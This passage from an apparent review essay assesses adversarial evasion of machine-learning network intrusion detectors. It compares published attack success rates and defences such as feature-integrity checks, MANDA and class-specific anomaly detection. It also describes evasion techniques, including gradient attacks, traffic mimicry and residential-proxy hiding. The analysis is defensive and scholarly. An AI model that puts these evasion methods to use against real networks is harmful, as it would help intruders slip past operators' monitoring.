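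That experiment covered only three days and used edited records. It also tested attacks that depend on the exact position of a model's decision boundary, which moves with every retraining. Impersonation depends more on what benign traffic looks like, which probably changes more slowly, so daily retraining may protect less against it.

Attackers can also succeed with only partial knowledge of a detector's features. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that detectors tend to use similar features, since they all summarize the same kind of traffic, and that an expert could guess some of them. They describe an attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that needed only this partial knowledge and reduced detection from 99.9% to 70%. They reject most threat models in their survey but call this scenario realistic. In another case they review, an attacker who altered packets and received feedback evaded a botnet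 detector almost 80% of the time after a few dozen queries.

Even blind changes sometimes work. elShehaby and Matrawy tested an attack that adds meaningless data to packets, using real malware traffic from MCFP and four detectors:

| Detector | Success with TCP traffic | Success with UDP traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% |
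| Convolutional neural network | 0% | 38.4% |

Whether the attack works depends on which model the defender chose, and the attacker cannot see that choice. This makes the attack unreliable, but someone who attacks many networks might not need it to work every time.

### Changing the traffic may spoil the attack

Some changes that would hide an attack also defeat its purpose. A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with traffic. If the attacker adds long delays between packets, the traffic looks more ordinary, but the server may cope with it easily. elShehaby and Matrawy note that a destination computer discards packets with faulty headers, and that rewriting the content of an attack on a database will probably disable the attack. They complain that researchers tend to check whether the detector misses the altered traffic, but not whether that traffic still does harm.

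Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), at the University of Sannio in Italy, applied two popular attack methods to records of normal and denial-of-service traffic. In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, they argue that the resulting misclassifications might come from distortion of the traffic classes, not from weaknesses in the model, and suggest that some reported evasions may therefore not be detector errors.

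Suppose an edit reduces a flood from 10,000 requests per second to 10. The dataset still labels the record as an attack, so a benign verdict counts as a successful evasion, even though the flow would now be harmless and the verdict is arguably correct. Limiting the size of the edits does not solve this problem. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* gives the example of a loan application in which changing one column from "employed" to "unemployed" makes it describe someone in a very different position.

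Catillo and colleagues call their results an initial warning, which matters most for denial of service because the harm from such attacks depends on volume. A login with a stolen password, by contrast, does the same damage however long it takes. The altered attacks that Han and colleagues replayed also kept working. elShehaby and Matrawy's broader claim that altering packets will probably break an attack seems too strong, because they themselves judge that the three practical attacks they reviewed keep their malicious function.

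Evading detection may still make an attack less effective. Someone guessing passwords who has to slow down to look normal will make fewer guesses per hour. A detector that slows an attacker down in this way has some value even if it never raises an alert, and an attack success rate does not measure that value.

### The benchmark data contain errors

CIC-IDS2017 is among the most widely used benchmarks for intrusion detection. Zaro recounts the history of its corrections in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Engelen and colleagues found systematic errors in how the dataset grouped packets into flows and labelled them. Liu and colleagues then measured how common such errors were in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and released improved versions of both. Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors substantially changed reported detection performance.

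The improved CIC-IDS2017 still needed cleaning. Zaro dropped rows with missing or infinite values, which left about 2.1 million flows, then removed another 384,774, or 18%. All but 28 of these were exact copies of other flows with the same label. A random split can put one copy in the training data and another in the test data, where the detector can classify it correctly just by having memorized the first. The other 28 belonged to groups of identical flows with conflicting labels, which no detector could have classified correctly.

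elShehaby and Matrawy found different faults in the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Thousands of numbers were in text format, and in one column four records out of millions had values near 6,000 while the rest stayed below about 1,500. Outliers like these can distort the rescaling of features. The earliest studies in the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues have a more basic problem, since they relied on data from 1999.

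These faults make published results less trustworthy, but they do not all exaggerate the danger. If a detector has learned a quirk of the dataset instead of a sign of malice, an edit that removes the quirk may defeat it too easily. But duplicates can make a detector look better than it is. The sensible response is to repeat the experiments on corrected data, as Zaro did.

### Building a detector from features that attackers cannot easily change

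If attackers can change only some features, a defender could train the detector on the others. For this purpose, elShehaby and Matrawy designed the Perturb-ability Score, which gives 0 to the features hardest to change and 1 to the easiest. In the UNSW-NB15 dataset, for example, the destination address and the type of service score 0, while the connection's duration scores high.

elShehaby and Matrawy compared the ranking with published traffic-space attacks and found that most of the features those attacks would affect had high scores. The attacks mainly changed the size and timing of the packets the client sends. They based this comparison on their reading of the papers and did not measure the changes.

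Dropping features could reduce accuracy, so four kinds of detector were each trained twice, once with all the usable features and once with only those scoring zero. On UNSW-NB15 and the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the F1 score never fell by more than 0.003. Recall on UNSW-NB15 stayed above 99.8%.

The UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 results are harder to interpret because the detectors received the region of the destination address and the application associated with the destination port. In a dataset recorded on a test network, such information might reveal which machines the researchers chose to attack. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that addresses can create false associations but argue that regions carry less risk. They also left addresses out of their MCFP experiment, where selecting features lowered F1 by no more than 0.0005. The small loss therefore does not seem to depend on addresses.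 But the data may have been too easy to show a larger loss, since the detectors were already close to perfect.

They also tested masking, which replaces the value of a risky feature with a typical one, such as its average in the training data. Masking during both training and use worked about as well as dropping the feature. Masking only after training is more convenient because it can be applied to an existing detector, but it is less dependable. On MCFP, it reduced the support vector machine's F1 from 0.99 to 0.44, and its recall to 31%, because the model still relied on values that were no longer informative. Adjusting the thresholds and making other corrections raised F1 for malicious traffic to 0.82.

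Masking and adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the training data, both reduced the success rate of the blind packet attack from as much as 39.4% to zero. Masking also stopped the two constrained attacks on UNSW-NB15 that had succeeded 20% and 60% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the success rates of those two attacks to 0.8% and 3.9%, but generating the training examples took about 40 minutes for each attack.

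The zeros are less impressive than they look. The detector ignores the high-scoring features, so an attack that changes only those features will fail almost by definition. The results show that the score identified the features these attacks relied on, but an attacker who knows which features remain might still evade the detector.

### How far known attacks can move before detectors miss them

Zaro measured how much an attacker could gain under realistic limits on which features can change. The experiment used corrected CIC-IDS2017 data and four detectors: a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. The networks were a 1D-CNN, which detects patterns across neighbouring columns, and an FT-Transformer, which learns how much weight to give each feature in relation to the others. Zaro set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate and ran the experiment five times with different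 samples.

The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the timing, number and size of the packets it sent, along with totals and rates for the whole flow. It could not change the server's responses, the protocol or certain markers in packet headers. Zaro limited each change with a budget, measured in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. For a feature with value x, whose standard deviation on that scale is σ, a budget of ε lets the attacker multiply or divide 1 + |x| by up to e^(εσ). For a typical feature, this factor is 1.9 at a budget of 0.2 and 5 at a budget of 0.5. Zaro considers budgets up to 0.2 plausible for a real attacker and treats 0.5 as a stress test.

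Several attack methods searched for the most damaging changes within these limits. Some used gradients, while others repeatedly queried the detector for its exact score, which a real attacker could rarely do. The table gives the lowest detection rate that any method produced.

| Detector | No attack | Budgets up to 0.2 | Budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
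| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% |

The neural networks did fairly well until the budget reached 0.5, when the 1D-CNN missed more than four in five attacks. Random changes of the same size lowered its detection rate only to 96.7%, so the drop came from choosing the changes carefully.

The tree ensembles' results barely changed, which could have meant that the attack methods were too weak. Zaro therefore ran an exact search on up to 200 flows from each type of attack in each run. The search looked for any permitted combination of changes that would bring a flow below the threshold, and could prove when none existed. At a budget of 0.2, it proved that at least 99.8% of flows could not evade the random forest and 100.0%, after rounding, could not evade XGBoost. At 0.5, the figures were 98.8% and 99.3%. Over all the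 runs, the search found 55 evasions and left 49 flows undecided.

This is strong evidence that the trees were robust under Zaro's rules. Zaro suspects, but has not checked, that many of the trees' decisions depend on server responses and header markers, which the attacker could not change. That would fit elShehaby and Matrawy's good results with features that are hard to change. The attacks did not have to correspond to real packet sequences, although Zaro found that making the altered records internally consistent hardly changed the results.

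Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, got a very different result for XGBoost when the attacker could change any feature. They averaged its accuracy on UNSW-NB15 records over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The average was 0.89 under the ZOO attack and 0.30 under Square Attack.

ZOO makes tiny changes to estimate which direction will lower the score. A tree's score changes only when a value crosses one of its thresholds, so most tiny changes have no effect and give ZOO no direction to follow. Square Attack makes larger random changes and keeps those that help. A researcher who used only ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was far safer than it was.

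Rajhans and Khawarev used different data and a different scale from Zaro, so the gap between the two sets of results does not measure the effect of limiting the attacker to certain features. The gap is still a reason not to treat tree ensembles as robust in general. Rajhans and Khawarev tested 300 records in a single run, and many of their altered records may be impossible to produce.

### Why these results do not settle impersonation

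Zaro's attacks all stay close to a known attack, but impersonation may require much larger changes. For example, a malicious connection might last 4 seconds and an ordinary one 10 minutes. With the typical factor of 1.9, a budget of 0.2 would let the attacker stretch the malicious connection to 8.5 seconds, because (1 + 4) × 1.9 − 1 = 8.5. Even a budget of 0.5 would allow only 24 seconds. A detector could pass the tests at both budgets and still miss a malicious connection stretched to 10 minutes.

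*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) defines an attack that is closer to impersonation. Like D2TC, it moves malicious flows towards the benign average without guaranteeing that an attacker could produce the altered flows. Larger changes are probably harder to reproduce with real packets, so testing them also brings back the critics' first objection.

Zaro also tested the detectors on attacks very different from any they had trained on. For each of six attack families, Zaro removed the family from the training data, retrained the detectors and measured how much of that family they caught.

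| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Average of all six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The average includes botnet and web attacks, but each run had too few of these to draw separate conclusions about them. Every detector caught distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because they resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in the training data.

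Results also varied between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs but only about a quarter in the other three. Whether it detected a new attack could depend on which flows happened to be in its training sample.

The gap between robustness and detection of unseen attacks ranged from 24 to 72 percentage points. It remained when Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic. The gap also appeared on corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, so faulty data cannot easily explain it. On the corrected data, average detection of unseen families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN.

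Two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic did worse, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack triggers an alert only if it looks stranger than 99% of benign flows. Benign traffic includes many odd connections that an impersonator can imitate.

Unseen attacks differ from impersonation in two ways: nobody designed them to look benign, and a disguised version of a known attack keeps some features that the attacker cannot change. Detection rates on unseen families are therefore not an accurate measure of how well a detector would handle a thorough disguise, though robustness to small changes probably overstates it. A better test would move real traffic much closer to benign behaviour while keeping the attack working.

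### What real intruders do to blend in

Public reports describe many intruders who try to look ordinary, but they usually do so by choosing a believable source or service, not by adjusting flow features. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) describes networks that rent out access to people's home and office internet connections. The software that provides this access comes hidden in products such as streaming boxes, phone apps and pirated games, often without the owner's knowledge. An intruder's traffic then appears to come from an ordinary household.

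The security company GreyNoise investigated one such operation, and its report *skynox7* says the operation hijacked 143 devices in 34 countries. According to IntelFusions' *Hackers hijack 143 edge devices to resell their bandwidth* (2026), the research began when a customer searched its login records and noticed addresses that GreyNoise had marked as malicious. The logins came from homes in plausible locations and could have been legitimate, but several users were logging in from the same home address, which exposed the intruders. The customer later confirmed a serious intrusion.

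Malware can also hide its traffic by using a familiar service. IntelFusions' *New Linux backdoor turns hacked routers into proxy nodes* (2026) describes ClingSTUN, a backdoor that the security company Fortinet found on routers, cameras and other devices. ClingSTUN contacts the same public servers that voice and video apps use to set up calls, so its traffic blends in with theirs.

These cases support the critics' view that real attackers prefer simple methods. None of the reports mentions gradients or a substitute detector, or establishes that the attackers were trying to evade a learned detector. But the cases also show that intruders make some effort to look normal, and that they can do so without knowing anything about the defender's model.

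The Perturb-ability Score does not account for home proxies. It gives critical network addresses a zero because changing them would break the connection, but a home proxy lets an intruder change the source address that the defender sees while keeping the connection working. A detector that treated a residential address as a reliable sign of an ordinary user would be easy to fool.

Reports like these cover only intrusions that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often imitation succeeds. An attacker who matched benign flow features well enough to avoid every alert would be unlikely to appear in them.

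## The case for feature-integrity checks

The bytes, packets, duration and rates in a flow record all describe the same packets, so each value limits what the others can be. An attacker who wants malicious traffic to pass for ordinary traffic must therefore copy the relations between values as well as the values themselves. Defenders who favour feature-integrity checks argue that these relations are hard to copy, even though single values are easy, so an impostor's record will contain inconsistencies. The check runs separately from the detector and can reject a record that the detector has labelled benign.

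How well these checks work depends on where the impersonation happens. An attacker who edits a record after the extractor has produced it may well break the arithmetic relations between its values. If the attacker sends disguised packets instead, the extractor computes every value from those packets, so the relations still hold. Most published tests of these checks use edited records.

### Ranges and arithmetic

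The simplest checks test one value at a time. A packet count must be a whole number, a duration cannot be negative, and the protocol field must contain a real protocol. An operator can also reject any value outside the range seen in the training data. These checks catch careless forgeries and broken software, but they do little against impersonation, because an impersonator picks values that are common in benign traffic. The mimicry experiment in *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage* confined the chosen features to the middle 90% of benign values, so a range check on those features would have accepted every altered record.

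A derived-feature identity is harder to satisfy because it ties several values together. Consider an invented record with invented limits:

| Feature | Value | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 60,000 | 0 to 1,000,000 |
| Duration | 2 seconds | 0 to 600 seconds |
| Bytes per second | 9,000 | 0 to 500,000 |

Each value is within its range, so the record passes three range checks. But 60,000 bytes in 2 seconds is 30,000 bytes per second, not 9,000, so the record fails the check that the rate equals bytes divided by duration. This failure does not show which value is false. Someone may have lowered the rate, but a true duration of 6.7 seconds or a true total of 18,000 bytes would explain the mismatch equally well.

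A forger who knows about the identity can write 30,000 in the rate column. The record then passes, but the detector receives the high rate that the forger presumably wanted to hide. To keep both the 60,000 bytes and the rate of 9,000, the forger must stretch the connection to 6.7 seconds. That delay would hardly matter to a thief copying a file, but it would cut a flood's traffic rate by 70%. Checking the identity can therefore make some attacks less effective, though it does not rule out imitation.

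The check also needs some tolerance, because software rounds numbers. If a program stores durations in whole seconds, a flow of 60,000 bytes that lasted 2.4 seconds could have a stored duration of 2 and a stored rate of 25,000. It would fail the identity although nobody had altered it.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) covers all these cases by defining a valid record as one whose features satisfy a list of constraints. A constraint can be a limit on one feature, such as xᵢ > 0, an upper limit on the sum of two features, or a nonlinear relation such as xᵢ/xⱼ ≤ xₖ. Written as a constraint, the identity in the example is bytes − rate × duration = 0.

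In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro measured how often edited records break such rules. Checking the study's eight identities would have raised no false alarms on unmodified flows. On average across the identities that involved a changed feature, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke the identity. The share was at least 74% even at the smallest perturbation budget, where a typical feature changed by no more than about 18%.

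Such a check is simple and seems to catch nearly all attacks that leave the features inconsistent, but an attacker can evade it by keeping them consistent. Zaro repeated the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step, so that all eight identities held. At the largest budget, the 1D-CNN caught 20.7% of the repaired flows and 18.7% of the unrepaired ones. The FT-Transformer caught 65.6% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The attacks therefore worked about as well without the inconsistencies, which were a by-product of editing features without updating the ones that depend on them.

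### Relations learned from data

Identities follow from the definitions of the features, while other relations are only tendencies. For example, flows with more packets usually carry more bytes, but a long exchange of tiny packets is legitimate. Checking tendencies covers more than checking identities, but also causes some false alarms.

In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues note that popular attack methods are not designed to preserve correlations between features. They expect that a defender could easily filter out the resulting inputs by turning known correlations into simple rules.

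*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes algorithms that learn these rules from data and express them as logical clauses, so nobody has to write them by hand. The researchers altered records from intrusion-detection and phishing datasets using PGD, a standard attack that follows the model's gradients in many small steps. Up to 82% of the altered records broke the learned rules. Adjusting altered records to satisfy the rules again restored 34% of the model's accuracy in one domain. The researchers concluded that attackers probably have less room to exploit such models than earlier work had suggested.

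This result is more encouraging than Zaro's, where restoring consistency changed almost nothing. The two are compatible because Zaro enforced eight equations, which an attack could satisfy by recalculating a few columns. Learned rules can also cover tendencies, so forcing a record to obey them may undo more of the attack. But the rules depend on the quality of the data they were learned from, and new but legitimate traffic could also violate them.

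A designer can also add relations that the data did not originally have. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues proposed such engineered constraints in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) and found them as effective as adversarial training. Their constraints are non-convex, so a record halfway between two valid records may be invalid. This probably hinders attacks that alter a record in small steps, because the path to a valid disguise can pass through invalid records.

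### What a failed check can establish

A record that fails an operator's check was probably either altered by someone or produced by a software error. If a record from a researcher's simulated attack fails the same check, the attack was unrealistic, because no traffic could have produced that record. It is easy to mistake the rejection of these impossible records for protection against real intruders.

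The clearest evidence comes from *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a study by Espindola, Santin and colleagues presented at a Brazilian security symposium in 2026. They trained a neural network on UNSW-NB15 and attacked it with 4,937 denial-of-service records. It had detected 4,788 of these before they were altered. The attacker knew everything about the neural network and edited the 24 timing features, the 25 volume features or both.

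Espindola and colleagues applied eight checks to each record:

- The dataset stores the number of bytes in two separate columns, which must agree. Three checks cover the whole flow, the client's packets and the server's packets.
- The variance of the packet lengths must equal the square of their standard deviation.
- The average packet length must lie between the shortest and the longest. Again, there is one check for the whole flow and one for each direction.
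- If the server sent nothing, all 13 features that describe its packets must be zero.

Each flow undergoes seven of these checks, because the last one replaces the check on the server's packet lengths when the flow has no server packets. The researchers allowed for rounding, so two byte counts near 30,000 could differ by about 0.3 and still pass. All 4,937 original records passed.

They also measured how much the attacks changed the correlations between features. A correlation runs from −1, when one feature falls as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together. They computed it for every pair of features before and after the attack, then averaged the size of the changes. If a pair's correlation went from 0.8 to 0.5, it contributed 0.3 to the average.

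The table shows results at the largest permitted change. FGSM and PGD both follow the network's gradients, but FGSM moves in a single direction while PGD adjusts its direction as it goes.

| Features edited | Method | Attack success rate | Average correlation change | Successful evasions that broke a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 0.200 | 2.0% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 0.214 | 56.3% |
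| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.068 | 98.7% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 0.063 | over 99.9% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.286 | 98.5% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 0.267 | 99.8% |

When the attacks edited volume features, almost every successful evasion had features that contradicted each other. Only one of the 3,895 evasions in the volume-only PGD test passed all the checks. But FGSM's timing edits passed the checks 98% of the time, and their success rate was about the same as that of its edits to both kinds of feature. The checks missed most timing edits because they catch only the contradictions they were written to find, and seven of the eight concern only bytes and packet lengths. The only timing edits that failed the checks were those that gave timing values to server packets in flows where the server had sent no packets.

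Correlations partly filled that gap. Editing the timing features changed the correlations about three times as much as editing the volume features did, and reversed the sign of 60 to 66 of the 219 strongest. Editing volume alone reversed none. So each method was sensitive to changes that the other mostly missed. But correlation change was measured across a whole set of records, against the unaltered originals. An operator has no originals to compare with, and cannot use the measure to identify a single bad flow.

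The most important result came from a test in which the researchers altered packets instead of records and let the usual software extract the features. They changed the timing, the packet lengths or both, by several amounts. Every resulting record passed the checks. None of the strong correlations reversed direction, and the average correlation change at the largest setting was at most 0.034.

The byte counts had to match because a program that fills two columns from the same packets puts the same number in both, whether or not the packets are hostile. These eight checks therefore offer no protection against an attacker who can only send traffic. They could catch an attacker who has gained access to the records between the extractor and the detector, which Espindola and colleagues treat as a separate kind of exposure. The researchers measured evasion only for the edited records, so the test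 with altered packets does not establish how many of those consistent flows would have fooled the network. They also studied only one neural network and one type of attack.

The distinction matters for judging defences as well as attacks. Catillo and colleagues advise "extreme caution" when using feature-space attacks to draw lessons about training or defending detectors. If most of the altered records in an experiment are impossible, a defence can score well by recognising them, but it may not do as well against disguised traffic.

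### Comparing a record with the rest of its class

A record can satisfy every equation and still look unlike anything the network normally produces. The next kind of check is meant to learn what records in a class look like overall, and to use that to test whether a given record belongs to the class.

MANDA, which first appeared in 2021, was an early attempt. Wang and colleagues believed it was the first detector of adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) for machine-learning intrusion detection. It builds on the idea that records of one class form a cluster, or manifold, in the space of possible records. The intrusion detector classifies a disguised attack as benign, but the attack should still lie close to the cluster of malicious records it came from. MANDA looks for records whose cluster doesn't match the intrusion detector's verdict.

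Its first component, called Manifold, assigns a record to a cluster by comparing it with labelled records nearby and along the same structure. This gives a pair of probabilities p, for benign and malicious. The intrusion detector gives its own pair, q. The score is

‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖,

where the bars denote the length of a vector. If both are certain that the record is malicious, then p = q = (0, 1) and the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the cluster is certainly malicious but the detector's verdict is certainly benign, the score is 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59.

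The second component, DB, tests whether a record lies close to the detector's decision boundary. Many attacks stop there because they make the smallest change that works. DB makes many copies of the record, adds a little random noise to each, and collects the detector's outputs. Its score is the average length of those outputs minus the length of their average. If the noise never affects the verdict, the score is 0. If it flips a fully confident verdict half the time, the score is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. MANDA feeds both components' scores into a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which the researchers trained on both altered and unaltered records.

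They tested MANDA and Artifact, an earlier detector of altered inputs, on denial-of-service and normal traffic from NSL-KDD, with equal numbers of altered and unaltered records. The table shows the share of altered records each method caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly, and CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that succeeds.

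| Method | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold alone | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| DB alone | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| MANDA (both) | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Artifact | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

The paper's abstract gives MANDA's detection rate as 98.41%, but in the detailed results that figure is for Manifold alone. Adding the second component slightly reduced detection at this setting. The second component did help on CICIDS2017, where MANDA could catch 95% of altered records with false-positive rates of 2.5% to 7.0%, compared with 3.8% to 9.4% for Manifold. Artifact did better than the table suggests when the researchers allowed it to flag 15% of unaltered records, catching more than 96% of altered records under each attack on NSL-KDD.

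These false-positive rates would all be too high for a busy network, especially since the false alarms would add to those from the intrusion detector itself.

Wang and colleagues took more care than most to keep the altered records plausible. They did not change categories such as the protocol, kept values valid, changed correlated features together and limited each change to 5% of the feature's range. They call the result a problem-space attack, though they built it by editing features and concede that some records might still be invalid or harmless. The CW attack reduced the intrusion detector's accuracy from 90.6% to 42.7% under these limits, and to zero without them. This supports the view that keeping records consistent weakens the attack, although the cap on the size of the changes accounts for part of the difference.

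MANDA's central assumption is more of a problem. Wang and colleagues reason that a record far from the malicious cluster and close to the benign one would have lost its malicious character, and so would no longer be an attack. That is plausible for floods, whose harm shows up in their volume, but not for a login with a stolen password, which may look the same as a real user's login in a flow record. Manifold would have no disagreement to detect in a complete impersonation, and MANDA's design excludes that case by defining it as not an attack.

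Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, also object that nobody had tested MANDA on transferred attacks, in which the attacker prepares records against a substitute model and then uses them on the real one. They consider such attacks more realistic. In their own tests, on data from car-charging stations and a room full of sensors, existing detectors of altered inputs failed when they had to work across different models and attacks. Training on a small set of slightly altered examples helped. They left statistical methods out of the tests because sensors drift over time and because such methods can mistake unusual but harmless data for an attack.

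### Judging a record by the label it received

An anomaly detector usually compares a record with all the normal data it was trained on. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, argue that this comparison is too broad. A slightly altered record may look normal among all the data, because it resembles the class it came from, but may look out of place among records of the class the model now assigns it to. Their method, Class-Specific Anomaly Detection (CSAD), therefore trains a separate anomaly model for each class and applies the one for the predicted class.

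CSAD can use different anomaly models. Itzhakev and colleagues tried two that examine a record's values:

- An isolation forest splits the data at random, again and again. A record that soon ends up alone is unusual.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar records well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. Here the limit was two standard deviations above the average error for the class.

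A third version uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction. For each class, the researchers recorded the smallest and largest contribution each feature made on unaltered training data. They counted a record as suspicious if any feature's contribution fell outside its range.

They tested CSAD on three datasets, none of which contains network traffic. One labels some Twitter users as hateful, another covers intensive-care patients, and the third records the quality of video streams. The seven attacks targeted four kinds of tree ensemble. Two of them refined each altered record by querying the target, usually hundreds to more than 100,000 times. The other five used a substitute model and sent only the finished record to the target.

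CSAD caught the querying attacks far more often than the attacks prepared on a substitute. Against one of the querying attacks, the isolation forest flagged every altered record on the Twitter data and 95% to 97% on the hospital data, with a false-positive rate below 5%. On the video data, it flagged at most about a quarter of the records altered by the same attack. CSAD missed almost all of the substitute-based attacks on the video data. On the Twitter data, those attacks changed about 7 features per record, compared with about 103 for the querying attacks.

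This pattern is a problem for using CSAD in intrusion detection. Apruzzese and colleagues judged that an attacker can seldom get feedback from a network detector, so the noisy attacks that CSAD catches best are also the least likely in this setting.

To test the class-specific idea itself, the researchers ran the SHAP version twice, once against the data as a whole and once against the predicted class. These are some of the results:

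| Data and model | Attack | Flagged against all data | Flagged against predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, XGBoost | HopSkipJump (querying) | 6.6% | 67.6% |
| Intensive care, LightGBM | Substitute, random features | 3.8% | 22.3% |
| Intensive care, random forest | HopSkipJump (querying) | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Video, random forest | HopSkipJump (querying) | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Video, random forest | Substitute, random features | 13.8% | 0.0% |

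Comparing within the class usually detected more altered records, sometimes far more, but in a few cases the broader comparison did better. Detection rates ranged from zero to nearly nine in ten. These figures cover only altered records. A narrower definition of normal will tend to flag more ordinary records too, so the gain would be easier to judge if the false-alarm rates were also given.

Checks on feature values and checks on feature contributions flagged different records. In one test on the video data, the value-based checks missed almost all the altered records, while the SHAP version flagged 90.3% of them. On the Twitter data, the isolation forest caught nearly all the records from an attack on XGBoost, while SHAP flagged about a quarter. Itzhakev and colleagues recommend monitoring both values and contributions. They also found that some very small changes triggered an alarm, which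 weakens the common assumption that smaller changes are harder to notice.

A two-class intrusion detector always labels a successful impostor "benign", so CSAD would compare it with benign traffic, much as an ordinary anomaly detector does. Zaro's two anomaly detectors, also an isolation forest and an autoencoder, were trained on benign flows and missed most attacks. CSAD would probably help more in a detector that sorts traffic into many classes, such as web browsing, video calls and file transfers, because traffic within each class varies less.

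### Two detectors built around one attack

Some checks look for traces of a particular method of disguise. In July 2026, Bunzel and Siwakoti presented two in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The checks are designed to protect systems that train an autoencoder only on benign traffic and raise an alert when it reconstructs a piece of traffic badly. They are designed to detect PANDA, an attack that converts packets into an image so that methods from image recognition can alter it. Each image has 235 rows, one per packet, and 235 columns of zeros and ones. PANDA changes only the first 32 columns, which encode the time since the previous packet.

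The Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) uses this. It compares each picture with the autoencoder's reconstruction, adds up the errors, and calculates what share of the total falls in the timing columns. If the errors were evenly spread, the share would be 32/235, or about 14%. RLD raises an alarm when the share reaches 16%. On traffic from cameras, the attack raised the average share from about 4% to 32%. For ARP spoofing, in which one machine on a local network poses as another, it raised the share from about 12% to 19%.

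RLD examined 39,058 unaltered pictures and as many altered ones. It wrongly flagged 2 of the unaltered pictures and missed 111 of the altered ones, a detection rate of 99.7%. But for port scans and a similar kind of probing involving one smart light bulb, it caught only 28% and 24% of the altered traffic. Since RLD missed just 111 pictures in total, these two cases must account for few of the altered pictures, and the overall rate mostly reflects other devices.

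The second detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), uses only timing. Its own small autoencoder is trained on the timing of unaltered traffic, and FPC flags a run of 235 packets when the reconstruction error exceeds 0.36, the 99th percentile of errors on unaltered traffic. FPC caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered runs (98.6%), with one false alarm.

Neither result clearly shows that the method would protect a real network. RLD was tested on pictures that had been altered in memory and never converted back into packets. Real timestamps come in whole microseconds and have to move forward, but the altered pictures did not follow these rules, so RLD may have been recognising, at least in part, timing that no network could produce. FPC was tested on traffic that had been saved as packets and read back in, which largely undid the disguise. Its success suggests that tampering leaves traces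 in the timing even after this step, but does not show that FPC would stop a disguise that still worked.

Bunzel and Siwakoti also designed both detectors knowing that PANDA changes only timing, and tested them against an attacker who did not know about them. They suggest training similar detectors for other parts of the packet, such as port numbers and lengths. That would widen coverage, but each new detector would add its own false alarms.

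### Going back to the packets

The most direct way to check whether a record matches its traffic is to keep the packets and recompute the record from them. A forged record would differ from the recomputed one even if the forger had repaired every identity and correlation. Espindola and colleagues extracted features from altered packets this way to get a realistic reference for their experiment, but did not propose it as a defence.

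Recomputing a flow record from the original packets could determine whether someone had changed it after extraction, without learning what normal traffic looks like. It would not expose an attacker who had shaped the packets, since the recomputed record would match the original. The operator would also have to store the packets, although one attraction of flow records is that a detector can work without packets.

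## Whether many features help the attacker or the defender

Most of the flow records described so far have between 25 and 88 features. An impersonator may have to imitate many of them at once, which would favour the defender. But every feature that contributes to the detector's score is another value the attacker might change to lower that score.

### How small changes add up

A linear detector, the simplest learned kind, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score and raises an alert if the score is high enough. An attacker who can move every feature by at most e does best by moving each one the full e in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by e times the sum of the absolute weights, or e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) for d features.

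To compare detectors with different numbers of features fairly, suppose the squares of the weights add up to 1. If all d weights are equal, each is 1/√d and their sum is √d, so the attacker can lower the score by e√d. For e = 0.1, that is 0.2 with 4 features and 0.9 with 81, even though each feature still moves by only 0.1.

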